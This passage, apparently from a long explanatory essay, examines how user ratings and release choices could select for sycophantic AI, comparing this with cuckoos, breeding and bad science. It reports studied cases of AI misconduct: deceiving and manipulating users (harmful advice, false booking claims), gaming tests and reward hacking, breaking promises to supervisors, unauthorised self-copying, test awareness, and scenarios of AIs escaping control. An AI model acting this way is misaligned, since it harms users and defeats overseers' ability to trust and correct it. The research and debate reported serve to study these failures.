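The choice of comparison may not explain everything. Someone describing a quarrel may mainly want support, while someone working out a tax bill wants the right number. Conlon and Schwardmann strengthened that incentive in some tasks by paying for correct answers. Their participants also tried both chatbots, so they could notice that one was less informative. Researchers could test the same range of sycophancy on both kinds of topic to find out how much each difference matters.

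If there is a bliss point, competition should move assistants toward it and then stop. Suppose users give the highest ratings to an assistant with a sycophancy level of 5, but level 2 would be best for them. Companies at level 2 and level 8 will both lose customers to one at level 4. The market settles at level 5, and the proxy gap stops growing. This would fit with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that newer models were not clearly more sycophantic than older ones, though developers' efforts to reduce sycophancy could also explain it.

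That conclusion assumes the bliss point stays where it is. If people get used to agreement and want more of it, competition will push models to agree more. Conlon and Schwardmann's data contain only indirect evidence on this. The ordinary chatbot's influence on decisions didn't change detectably over the ten tasks, which took about an hour. People who used AI at least weekly moved further away from their initial leaning. But an hour is short compared with months of use, and frequent users may differ from other people in many ways.

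Their experiment also raises doubts about whether an agreeable model is a worse one. The ordinary chatbot favoured the user's side, but it made people's choices less extreme on average. Those who initially leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chatbot. On tasks with a correct answer, their errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart.

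The ordinary chatbot made people less extreme, probably because it also told them things they hadn't considered. With the more sycophantic chatbot, this effect almost disappeared, but people didn't become more extreme than they were without any chatbot. They were more certain of their choices than after talking to the ordinary chatbot, but they rated the sycophantic one less useful. In this case, a developer who followed users' ratings would have kept the better assistant.

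### What happened when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

These experiments measure what people think of a chatbot after a few minutes. The history of GPT-4o, which received the sycophantic update in April 2025, also shows what some people wanted from a chatbot after more than a year.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and simultaneously removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the older model, and others missed its warmth or described losing a companion. The next day, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for paying users, and it returned within days. He later wrote that some people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier kinds of technology, and that suddenly removing models users depended on had been a mistake.

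On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. OpenAI said in the announcement that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

In August, the attachment raised GPT-4o's standing with some users but did nothing for GPT-5, even though OpenAI made both. It also kept GPT-4o available for about six months longer than the company had planned.

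It's less clear that this was an evaluator shift. People who had used GPT-4o for months may have grown fonder of its manner, or of that particular model. But people who liked its manner from the start were the most likely to keep using it, and they would have protested too. Others may not have wanted to change how they worked. OpenAI's announcement mentioned both the model's warmth and users who had needed more time to move tasks such as creative work.

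The retirement shows that a small group's attachment to a model doesn't keep it available if its owner wants to stop running it. In Alchian's example, travellers keep moving if they are on the road with petrol, but here one company also decides whether the petrol station stays open. The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people were attached, because free users couldn't choose GPT-4o and paying users had to select it. Conlon and Schwardmann note that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, so even 0.1% of its daily users may have been hundreds of thousands of people.

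Part of what people liked about GPT-4o outlasted the model because OpenAI chose to copy it into later ones. About a week after launching GPT-5, OpenAI made it warmer because users had found it too formal, and said that internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. When it announced GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI also said that feedback from people who preferred that model had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and pointed to new settings for warmth and enthusiasm. If OpenAI copied the warmth without the flattery, users got something they valued with little loss of honesty. User ratings alone can't confirm that it did, since users may like both warmth and flattery.

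## How well does the comparison with biological evolution hold?

OpenAI kept GPT-4o's warmth in later models, just as a dog breeder keeps a trait that buyers like. But many animals get food or mates from other animals by using signals that nobody selected on purpose. Those signals are the best evidence that one can become very good at influencing its audience without planning.

### A cuckoo in a reed warbler's nest

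Common cuckoos lay their eggs in the nests of smaller birds such as reed warblers. Soon after hatching, a cuckoo chick pushes the warblers' eggs and chicks out of the nest. As it grows, it needs about as much food as four warbler chicks, and the warblers bring it that much.

Reed warblers decide how much food to bring by the area of open mouths they see and how fast the chicks call. A cuckoo chick has only one mouth, but it calls so fast that it sounds like a whole brood. In *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls that mimic a brood*, Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998) tested the effect of the call by putting a single blackbird or song thrush chick, about the size of a cuckoo, into a reed warbler's nest. The warblers fed it less than they would feed a cuckoo. When the researchers also played recordings of a begging cuckoo or of a brood of warbler chicks, the warblers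 brought as much food as a cuckoo would get.

For the warblers, begging works like a score, and the true value of feeding a chick is what it adds to their own offspring. The score is useful when the chicks are theirs, because faster calling normally means more chicks or hungrier ones. A cuckoo chick gets a high score, although feeding it adds nothing to the warblers' offspring. The call could evolve without the chick understanding this, because cuckoos whose calls brought more food were more likely to survive, and their descendants inherited the call.

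Biologists use the term sensory exploitation, mainly in discussing mate choice, when a signal succeeds by triggering a response that the receiver already had for another reason. In *Female preference predates the evolution of the sword in swordtail fish*, Basolo (1990) attached artificial swords to the tails of male platyfish, a species whose males have none, and the females preferred those males. Praise from a chatbot may work in a similar way, since people liked praise long before there were chatbots.

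The cuckoo example supports the claim that a gap can widen under a fixed evaluator, because the cuckoo's call could improve while the warblers' rule stayed the same. It is weak evidence of how far AI models will go, because cuckoos have had very many generations to perfect the call and warblers can't retrain them.

Exploitation also doesn't have to grow without limit, because hosts evolve defences. Reed warblers throw out many eggs that don't look like their own. Langmore, Hunt and Kilner (2003), in *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection of brood parasitic young*, found that superb fairy-wrens in Australia abandoned about 40% of the Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chicks in their nests. But defences can also harm the host, since a bird that rejects eggs too readily sometimes throws out its own. Brooke, Davies and Noble (1998), in *Rapid decline of host defences in response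 to reduced cuckoo parasitism*, found that reed warblers at an English fen rejected fewer odd-looking eggs as cuckoos became rarer there.

Selection can also act more strongly on the exploiter than on the host. Dawkins and Krebs (1979), in *Arms races between and within species*, observed that a rabbit that loses a chase dies, while a fox that loses one only misses a meal. Similarly, a cuckoo that can't fool any host leaves no young, but many warblers never meet a cuckoo. Users of AI are somewhat like the warblers, because one flattering answer usually does them little harm and they have little reason to learn to spot it. Developers can respond much faster than birds, though, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering update.

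### Niche construction and Dawkins's reply

Some organisms change the conditions that select them, which biologists call niche construction. Beavers build a dam, the dam makes a pond, and the pond then favours beavers that swim well. Lewontin, whose three conditions define selection, expressed the idea in the 1980s as a pair of equations:

change in organisms = f(organisms, environment)

change in environment = g(organisms, environment)

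Lewontin argued that in the usual picture, only the environment appears on the right of the second equation, as if organisms had no effect on it. Evaluator shift has the same form as Lewontin's pair of equations, with models in place of organisms and evaluators in place of the environment. In Wei and colleagues' analysis, for example, one update changes the model and the other changes users' preferences. Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman (2003), in *Niche Construction*, argued that biologists should treat organisms' effects on their environment as a cause of evolution alongside natural selection.

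Dawkins (2004) replied in *Extended Phenotype – But Not Too Extended* that the term "niche construction" covers two different things. Genes that lead to better dams give the beavers carrying them better ponds, so those genes displace their alternatives. The dam is therefore an adaptation, just like the beaver's teeth. Many other effects on the environment are by-products, which he preferred to call "niche changing". An effect can evolve as an adaptation only if it helps the genes that cause it more than it helps their rivals.

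Oxygen is a clear example of a by-product. Early bacteria released so much of it that they transformed the atmosphere. This change affected every organism, whether or not its ancestors had produced oxygen, so selection couldn't have favoured bacteria for causing it.

Dawkins's condition is the same as the requirement that an evaluator shift benefit the lineage that caused it. Chatbot Arena's voters became harsher toward nearly every model, so that shift resembles the oxygen. If people who use one assistant for months become more lenient mainly toward that assistant, their leniency is more like a beaver's pond. Context swapping would be like moving the beavers to a different pond every night, so that good builders no longer benefited from their own dams.

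Supporters of niche construction answer that by-products matter too, because later organisms have to live with them. The point holds for evaluators. If fluent answers from all assistants make people check facts less, no lineage gains an advantage over the others, but the next round of selection will favour accuracy less.

### What varies, what passes on and how often

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions and that natural selection will then shape these systems in ways people don't want. Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that the conditions can hold for AI but call them minimal. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects.

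| | Typical biological evolution | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Where variation comes from | Mutation and recombination, mostly in small steps | Designed changes to data and methods, some of them large, plus chance differences between training runs |
| What successors inherit | Genes from one or two parents | Weights, data and recipes, some of them from rival companies |
| Number of generations | Often many thousands | A few releases a year, with thousands of updates inside each training run |
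| Who selects | Nobody | Developers, raters and buyers |

Computers copy a model's weights almost perfectly, so copying errors supply very little variation. People supply most of it, and they have some idea of what a change will do. A developer who suspects that a model flatters its users can design a candidate that doesn't, while a warbler population has to wait for a useful mutation.

AI lineages mix more than animal lineages do, because companies borrow methods from each other and build on openly published models. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection "loses traction" when lineages mix this much. Borrowing has two opposite effects on the proxy gap. If rivals copy the manner that made an assistant popular, the assistant loses its advantage, which weakens selection for shifts that benefit only one lineage. But copying also spreads the manner faster than one company could. The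 habit of mentioning AI spread this way when Hahm and colleagues trained ordinary models on biased comparisons.

Some success doesn't involve copying. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that a population can evolve even if its members never reproduce. GPT-4o succeeded without being copied when it stayed in ChatGPT for an extra six months.

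The small number of releases looks like a more serious difference. Hendrycks says that the number of generations matters more than the amount of time, and that AIs could one day go through many generations in minutes. Developers currently choose releases much more slowly. However, a process with more direct inheritance needs fewer generations, and Lo and Zhao (2026) calculated the number needed in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*.

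In their model, one of two actions succeeds in each generation, and only individuals that chose it reproduce. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if the share of its members choosing each action matches that action's chance of success, much as Ana did best by dividing her bets according to the coin's true odds. Lo and Zhao then changed one action's chance of success from 40% to 60%, when only one individual in 10,000 belonged to a lineage already suited to the new odds. They counted the generations the population took to eliminate 99% of its initial loss of growth.

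With natural selection alone, this took about 145 generations, because the rare lineage had to spread through the population. It took 22 generations when the other individuals could also learn. In each generation, they closed a tenth of their remaining distance from the best behaviour and passed on what they had learned. When they also tried a new variant each generation before learning, it took about six. At five releases a year, the pace of GPT-4o's major updates, the three versions would take 29 years, a little over four years and about 15 months. AI development is closer to the faster versions, since successors usually inherit what earlier models learned.

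Lo and Zhao repeated the analysis with an evaluator that aimed at the wrong behaviour. Learning and search moved the individuals toward the wrong target just as fast as toward the right one, and trying more variants sped this up. Natural selection could still correct the population as a whole, because reproduction depended on real results and the well-suited lineage hadn't followed the evaluator.

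This correction is slowest when the evaluator is nearly right. If the best behaviour is 60% and the evaluator aims at 65%, Lo and Zhao's formula implies that the remaining loss eventually halves every 64 generations, compared with about every four for a lineage stuck at the old 40%. Slight flattery that does users little harm could therefore last much longer than flattery that harms them badly, even in a market that rewarded only real results.

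### Will selection make AI selfish?

The best-known dispute about AI and evolution is over whether natural selection will favour selfish AIs, a larger danger than flattery. Hendrycks argues that competition will weaken safety measures, so that natural selection increasingly determines which AIs spread. Since natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, he expects the most influential AIs to be selfish. He imagines companies that replace the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". Their AIs would have more options and would generally outperform more scrupulous ones.

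*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with two colleagues, counts any trait as selfish if it expands AIs' influence at people's expense, whether or not the AI intends this. For example, an AI that helps people build more intelligent successors that are harder to understand would count as selfish.

Boudry and Friederich object that the argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions cover any selection, including dog breeding, but the tendency toward selfishness comes from blind selection, where nobody chooses which animals reproduce. Breeders have made many dogs docile by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from breeding. Competition between companies can also favour safety. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers wanted safety and regulators demanded it. Boudry and Friederich still agree that AIs would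 be dangerous if they escaped human control, copied themselves and competed, a scenario they call "going feral".

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, draw a similar line between "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. But they are less reassured by breeding. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, farmers bred animals for traits that didn't affect people's ability to control them, whereas developers breed AI for intelligence, which might affect it. According to the summary, imperfect control also selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

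In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry (2026) argues that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues respond that people can judge complex AIs only by their behavior, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without permission, though they say evolution didn't cause this. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry points out that breeders judged animals only by their visible traits until modern genetics.

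This exchange contains little evidence about how selection affects general-purpose AI. Chess programs perform one narrow task, so they are a weak guide to systems that act on the internet. The claim that selection for intelligence will erode control is a prediction. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, note that regulators would need measurable thresholds to tell breeding from an open ecosystem.

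The proxy gap can widen while people stay in full control, so it doesn't depend on who wins this dispute. Müller and colleagues ask who controlled whom as people bred cannabis for more THC. Boudry replies that this is just a familiar worry about addiction, and he thinks it's misleading to call such traits "selfish". Boudry and Friederich say the same of cocker spaniels. They argue that people's taste for floppy ears already explains why spaniels have them, without any need to claim that the dogs' genes manipulate breeders by making cute puppies.

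That seems right as an explanation. If users like praise and developers follow users' ratings, calling the models manipulative explains nothing further. But the explanation doesn't make the result any better for users. Boudry himself describes current AIs as obedient to the point of sycophancy and attributes this to strong pressure from companies, regulators and consumers, so on his account sycophancy is a product of domestication.

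Another of Boudry's objections bears more directly on the proxy gap. He argues that deception evolves in nature because deceivers leave more copies of their genes, whereas a language model in use gains nothing by deceiving anyone. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who writes in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* that selection in machine learning acts on parameters and training procedures rather than "whole systems facing survival pressures".

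This is true of the copy of a model that answers a particular question. But OpenAI used users' thumbs-up clicks on ChatGPT's answers in training, so a habit that earned more clicks could become more common in the next version. The habit is stored in the model's parameters, where Drexler says selection acts. The loop Boudry considers missing can therefore exist for a habit, even if the running model gains nothing from it.

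### Breeders also get what they didn't want

Domestication seems a better comparison for AI than wild evolution. Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández (2026), in *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”*, argue that Darwin saw the link between breeding and natural selection as a generalisation from evidence, and not only as a way to explain his theory. But the history of domestication isn't entirely comforting, because breeders can change a breed without meaning to. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which breeders aim to change a breed, from unconscious selection, in which they just keep their best animals and the breed changes anyway. A company that releases whichever model wins an A/B test, with no plan to make the model more flattering, is selecting unconsciously in his sense.

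Darwin also identified the weakness of breeding, in a line that Boudry and Friederich quote: "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Buyers who like flat faces in dogs have ended up with pugs and bulldogs that struggle to breathe. Boudry and Friederich mention potatoes that became poisonous during breeding.

Hens are a particularly useful case because the unwanted trait was aggression. Breeders who kept the best individual layers could also favour hens that did well by pecking their cage-mates. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) instead selected whole groups of related hens by how well they did when caged together. Between the second and fourth generations, deaths fell from 68% to 9% a year, and output rose from 91 to 237 eggs per hen.

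People controlled both kinds of breeding and aimed for more eggs. The docility of dogs therefore doesn't show that human control is enough to prevent selfish behaviour, because the outcome also depends on what the breeder measures. Muir's result supports Boudry and Friederich in another way, because the breeder could correct the problem within a few generations by measuring something else.

AI development has already produced a similar case in the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system that lets coding agents rewrite their own code and keeps the versions that do well on tests. Müller and colleagues see it as a step toward an open ecosystem. Boudry disagrees, because people set the tests that decide which agents have successors. But Lo and Zhao describe a descendant agent that, under this human control, got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers the test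 used to detect it.

In a milder example, Pilgrim and colleagues built a simulated market in which selecting for short answers also led to wrong ones. They say the agents' behaviour resembles the selfishness Hendrycks describes, although no agent pursued its own interests.

### Labs that publish more

Scientific research is a cultural example in which people do the selecting and methods pass from teacher to student. Smaldino and McElreath (2016) argue in *The natural selection of bad science* that rewarding scientists for publications can make research methods worse without anyone cheating. Successful labs train more students, who use the same methods when they start their own labs, so careless methods spread if they produce more publications.

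The model has 100 labs that test hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. Each lab has a level of effort, e, between 1 and 100. More effort makes false positives (results that seem to confirm a false hypothesis) less common, but it also slows the lab down. If W is a lab's chance of detecting a true effect, its rate of false positives is:

false positive rate = W / (1 + (1 − W) × e)

When labs detect 80% of true hypotheses (W = 0.8), a lab with an effort of 75 gets a false positive for 5% of the false hypotheses it tests, compared with 67% for a lab at the minimum effort of 1. But the higher-effort lab has only a 62.5% chance of starting a new study in each period, while the minimum-effort lab always starts one.

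| In 100 periods | Careful lab (effort 75) | Careless lab (effort 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses tested | 62.5 | 100 |
| True positive results | 5 | 8 |
| False positive results | 2.8 | 60 |
| Share of positive results that are false | 36% | 88% |

If journals publish only positive results, the careless lab publishes nearly nine times as much. It even makes more true discoveries, but readers can't tell them from the false ones.

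Smaldino and McElreath started the labs at an effort of 75. In each period, an old lab closed and the most successful of ten randomly chosen labs founded a new one with almost the same methods. Effort fell to near its minimum, and most published results were false.

Letting labs check each other's results slowed this decline but didn't stop it. In some runs, half of all studies were replications, and a lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what a new result earned. But only the most successful lab in each group founded a new one, and the most successful lab could be a careless one whose results nobody had checked yet.

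The evidence that this has happened in real science is weaker. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of research in the behavioural sciences published from 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this average showed no sign of rising or falling over the five decades. This suggests that repeated calls for larger studies didn't work, but it isn't evidence that methods got worse.

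Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model and confirmed its main results. They also found a coding error in the original that had hidden a brief period when labs did many replications.

Stewart and Plotkin (2021) made a more important criticism in *The natural selection of good science*. In the original model, labs can't improve the hypotheses they test. Stewart and Plotkin let labs spend effort on theory to find hypotheses that are more likely to be true. Selection could then favour careful methods and keep false positives low, even without replication.

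This is partly because carelessness gives a lab less of an advantage when more hypotheses are true. If half the hypotheses in the original model were true, the careless lab would publish less than three times as much as the careful one. That alone wouldn't make care the better strategy, and Stewart and Plotkin found that simply giving labs better hypotheses worked less well than letting them choose whether to invest in theory. For AI developers, the result suggests that the quality of the candidates matters as well as the quality of the test. If most proposed changes improve a model, a flawed test has fewer bad ones to reward.

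Another remedy is to stop rewarding the highest score. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, simulated funders who rejected proposals with weak methods and then chose among the rest at random. This reduced false discoveries, especially when journals also published more negative results. An AI developer could similarly require candidate models to pass independent tests, then choose at random among those that pass. User ratings would no longer affect the choice, so the developer would lose any information they contain about real quality.

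## How can selection be told apart from a model that plans?

Careless methods spread through the simulated labs although no scientist in the simulation planned it. A real scientist could cut corners deliberately to publish more, and the papers might look the same. Similarly, an AI model may praise its users out of a habit that earlier rounds of selection favoured, or because it works out that praise will earn it a better rating.

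### What "without intent" can mean

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes incentive from intent. An AI system has intent if it "can be understood as" reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. An incentive can exist without intent, for instance when training was too short for the system to pick it up.

The phrase "can be understood as" is close to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them. This is often the easiest way to predict a chess program, because one can assume it wants to win and look for a good move. Dennett thought that having beliefs and goals amounts to little more than being reliably predictable in this way.

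But the stance also works for selection. Someone could have predicted the sycophantic GPT-4o update by assuming that ChatGPT wanted thumbs-up clicks, even if training did all the adjusting. Dennett used the term "free-floating rationale" for a reason that selection has responded to but that the creature itself needn't represent, such as the reason for the cuckoo chick's fast call. Behaviour that suits a model's evaluator could therefore come from either selection or planning. To tell which, one has to ask whether the model itself adjusts the behaviour or whether the behaviour changes only when training or a developer changes the model.

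A praising assistant could lack intent in several ways:

- It has no representation of the evaluator. It compliments every draft, whoever wrote it.
- It has a representation that doesn't affect its answers. Its internal activity reveals which users like praise, but it praises everyone equally.
- It acts on a representation but has no goal concerning the evaluator. It notices that a writer is nervous and starts gently so that the criticism is easier to take in, whatever rating follows.

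There is evidence that models can represent information that doesn't show up in their behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined whether open models can tell test prompts from ordinary use. Neutral rewording broke this ability in 13 of 36 models, but a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could still separate the two kinds almost perfectly.

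Stricter definitions of intent are hard to apply. Carroll and colleagues describe one, modelled on criminal law, in which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. A chatbot usually doesn't see the user's rating, so it might not meet this definition even if it flattered people to get good ratings. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) instead defines intention by the reasons for which a system chooses an action, which researchers can test through its behaviour. They could check whether the assistant would still praise a draft if the rating were already fixed.

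### Harm aimed at the few who reward it

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model that treated users differently depending on how they would rate it. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round, they collected conversations, kept those with the best and worst feedback, and trained the model toward the best and away from the worst. The next round used the updated model.

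The simulated users wanted emotional support, help with bookings, advice about risky actions or a discussion of politics. Some were "gameable", meaning a model could get positive feedback from them by harmful means. After training, the model encouraged a chef recovering from addiction to take heroin before a critic's visit. It also told users it had made their bookings when the system had returned an error.

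In the emotional-support conversations, the researchers then made only 2% of users gameable. The model learned to behave harmfully toward these users and appropriately toward nearly everyone else. It identified the gameable users from descriptions of their character in the prompt, even when the descriptions didn't say they were gullible.

Standard tests missed much of this. The preprint *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) compares the trained models with the original on two sycophancy benchmarks and one for toxic language. Training often left the scores unchanged, even when every user was gameable. When 2% of users were gameable, the emotional-support model scored the same as the original.

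An average hides behaviour this narrow. If harmful answers go from never to always for 2% of users, the overall rate rises by only two percentage points. A benchmark whose prompts contain none of the cues may show no rise.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the benchmark scores. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them.

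In this case, feedback selected a policy that depends on who the user is, so it was both selection and a policy aimed at people. The model must represent something about the user and act on it, which rules out the first two ways of lacking intent. But it doesn't need to have a goal about the rating. A learned rule to encourage people who fit one description and be careful with everyone else would produce the same answers.

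Williams and colleagues looked for a goal in a trained model by giving it a private space to reason before answering. Its reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often included a willingness to deceive the user for the user's own benefit. In rare cases, it included openly harmful motives. The researchers don't treat these passages as proof of intent, because written reasoning may not reflect what produces an answer and the model had trained without this space.

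This kind of targeting would be harder to produce by choosing among finished models than by training. If a targeted habit raises the ratings of 2% of users by one point, the average rises by 0.02. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1, a developer would need about 20,000 ratings of each version for that difference to reach two standard errors. A large company can collect that many, but other differences between the versions would probably matter more. Training updates use the feedback on each conversation, so the habit doesn't have to be detectable in an average.

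The experiment involved no real people, so it doesn't show how many real users would reward harmful advice. The effect did appear in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Whether a user was gameable didn't change during training, so the results concern a fixed evaluator. The closest thing to an evaluator shift occurred within single conversations about risky actions, where the model learned to encourage users to do something harmful if they would give better feedback afterwards. When the researchers tried to reward effects over up to ten steps, training became unstable and the models were not much more harmful.

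### What four tests would show

The same praise can come from a habit or a plan, so researchers have to change something and see what happens to the behaviour.

| Test | If the model has only a habit | If the model acts on what it represents about the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model that the evaluator has changed | The behaviour stays the same until further training | The behaviour changes without any new rewards |
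| Give the model no information about scoring | The behaviour persists | The behaviour weakens, unless training has already taught the model what earns reward |
| Remove the outer loop | The habit stops spreading, if the outer loop was what favoured it | The behaviour can continue in models that already have it |
| Suppress the internal representation of the evaluator | Little changes | The behaviour weakens |

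The simplest way to run the first test is to state in the prompt what the evaluator now rewards. But a capable model may recognise this as a test and choose whatever it expects the testers to want. To avoid this, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader (the program that scores answers in training) rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no described behaviour to imitate.

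Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although breaking the promise would let them finish a coding task. The researchers ran this experiment on an early and a late checkpoint from a training run of OpenAI's o3, both from before any safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
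|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour, even though leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. That information wouldn't change a fixed habit of breaking promises.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over four checkpoints, the models increasingly followed the grader when it disagreed with users, leadership or an invented EU law. The results changed comparatively little when two of those other sources disagreed with each other, so later checkpoints learning more from documents doesn't fully explain the trend.

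This is good evidence that a representation of the grader guided action, but it comes from one training run. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the researchers had to adjust the documents and training extensively before the method worked. To check the method, they trained three models to please a known party, and it mostly identified the right party. It was least reliable for the model trained to please users, which still slightly favored the grader in three of four tasks.

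### When nobody tells the model about the scoring

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models on programming problems and scored their solutions with incomplete tests that had three loopholes. The models saw only the problems. Even so, about 65% of the main model's solutions eventually passed the flawed tests but failed almost all of the complete ones.

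Although the model never saw the tests, it evidently learned about them from its rewards. At regular points in training, the researchers showed it a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why. AI judges graded its replies. The model started to do noticeably well at judging correctness at about step 27, at predicting the tests' results at step 47, and at explaining loopholes at step 103. It began cheating frequently only at about step 164. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, by contrast, the agents couldn't learn from payments in this way because their weights never changed.

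These results don't show that the model used its knowledge when it wrote code, because the questions may have prompted it to think about loopholes that it otherwise ignored. Other parts of the experiment give better evidence about whether it used that knowledge.

At step 180, Beigi and colleagues made copies of the model and changed the scoring without telling them. In some copies, they closed two loopholes, and within 60 steps 85% to 91% of the cheating used the one still open. In another copy, they switched to the complete tests, and cheating fell from 40% to 6% of solutions within 20 steps and later to 3%. Each copy adjusted as new rewards arrived. This fits either explanation, because selection among habits would produce the same adjustment, and a model that plans would also have to learn about the change.

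The copy scored with the complete tests could still explain the loopholes about as well as before. When the researchers brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps, frequent cheating returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Correcting the evaluator stopped the cheating but did not remove whatever made it easy to relearn. That could be knowledge of the loopholes, or a suppressed habit that a few rewards could revive.

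### Removing the selection

Krueger and colleagues ran the third test on small learners that couldn't look ahead, and removing the outer loop nearly eliminated the behaviour. In a related test, Beigi and colleagues replaced the scores in a language model's inner loop with random numbers. Cheating then made up only 4% to 7% of solutions, and the model's ability to explain the loopholes fell back to roughly its starting level.

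A company could test the effect of its own release choices by maintaining two lineages of models. In the first, it would release the candidate that users rate highest. In the second, it would choose at random among candidates that pass the same safety and accuracy tests. If flattery grew only in the first lineage, choosing by ratings would be the cause. If it grew equally in both, the company should look for the cause in its training data and rewards. No AI company seems to have published such a comparison.

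This test would identify the source of the pressure, but not any model's motive. Selection can favour either a model that plans or one that has a useful habit. Changing how the company chooses the next release also won't stop a model that already plans to please its evaluator.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Beigi and colleagues also found patterns of internal activity that went with judging correctness, predicting the tests and explaining loopholes. Suppressing these patterns lowered the rate of cheating by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on coding problems without the evaluator fell only from 61% to 59%. The model therefore seems to have used what it represented about the tests to cheat. But suppression also reduced partly correct solutions and increased ordinary failures, so the model didn't simply switch from cheating to solving the problems honestly.

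Other models show similar signs. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's internal activity distinguished training tasks that were easier to cheat on, and did so more as training went on. Steering the model away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. The forum post *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* reports that steering a model away from a representation of automated grading made it more willing to give a better answer that would score worse. In a separate game experiment, the same steering made the model much more likely to play fairly, but under strong steering it often reinterpreted what the game was about, which makes the result hard to assess.

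These results depend on researchers having labelled the pattern correctly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that people or models usually choose labels afterwards, from the examples where a pattern is most active, and that even a good label may fail on new data. A pattern labelled "grader" might instead respond to the formatting of exam questions. Suppressing the pattern and measuring the effect is a stronger test than reading the label, but suppression can also disturb other things.

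These experiments show that some models respond to what an evaluator rewards, but none tested whether a model goes further and acts to make its evaluator more lenient.

### Does strong selection produce planners anyway?

One could object that the distinction between selection and planning is temporary. A habit such as praise suits only some evaluators. A model that works out who is scoring it can praise one rater and be blunt with another, and so score well with both. Strong enough selection should then favour models that do this, and "selection without intent" would describe only an early stage.

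There is some evidence that models can become more sensitive to grading during training. Højmark and colleagues found this in one model. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher reports that signs that a model suspected a test rose from 2% to 20.6% between early and late checkpoints of the same run. OpenAI also found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight over the course of some training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward is a simple goal for a model to acquire, and that the same reasoning applies to related goals, such as being selected.

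The post *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* re-examines the transcripts behind OpenAI's finding and disputes OpenAI's interpretation of them. It quotes the OpenAI researchers' statements that reasoning about grading isn't harmful in itself and that successful cheating in training remained very rare. Reasoning about grading may just be an attempt to understand the task.

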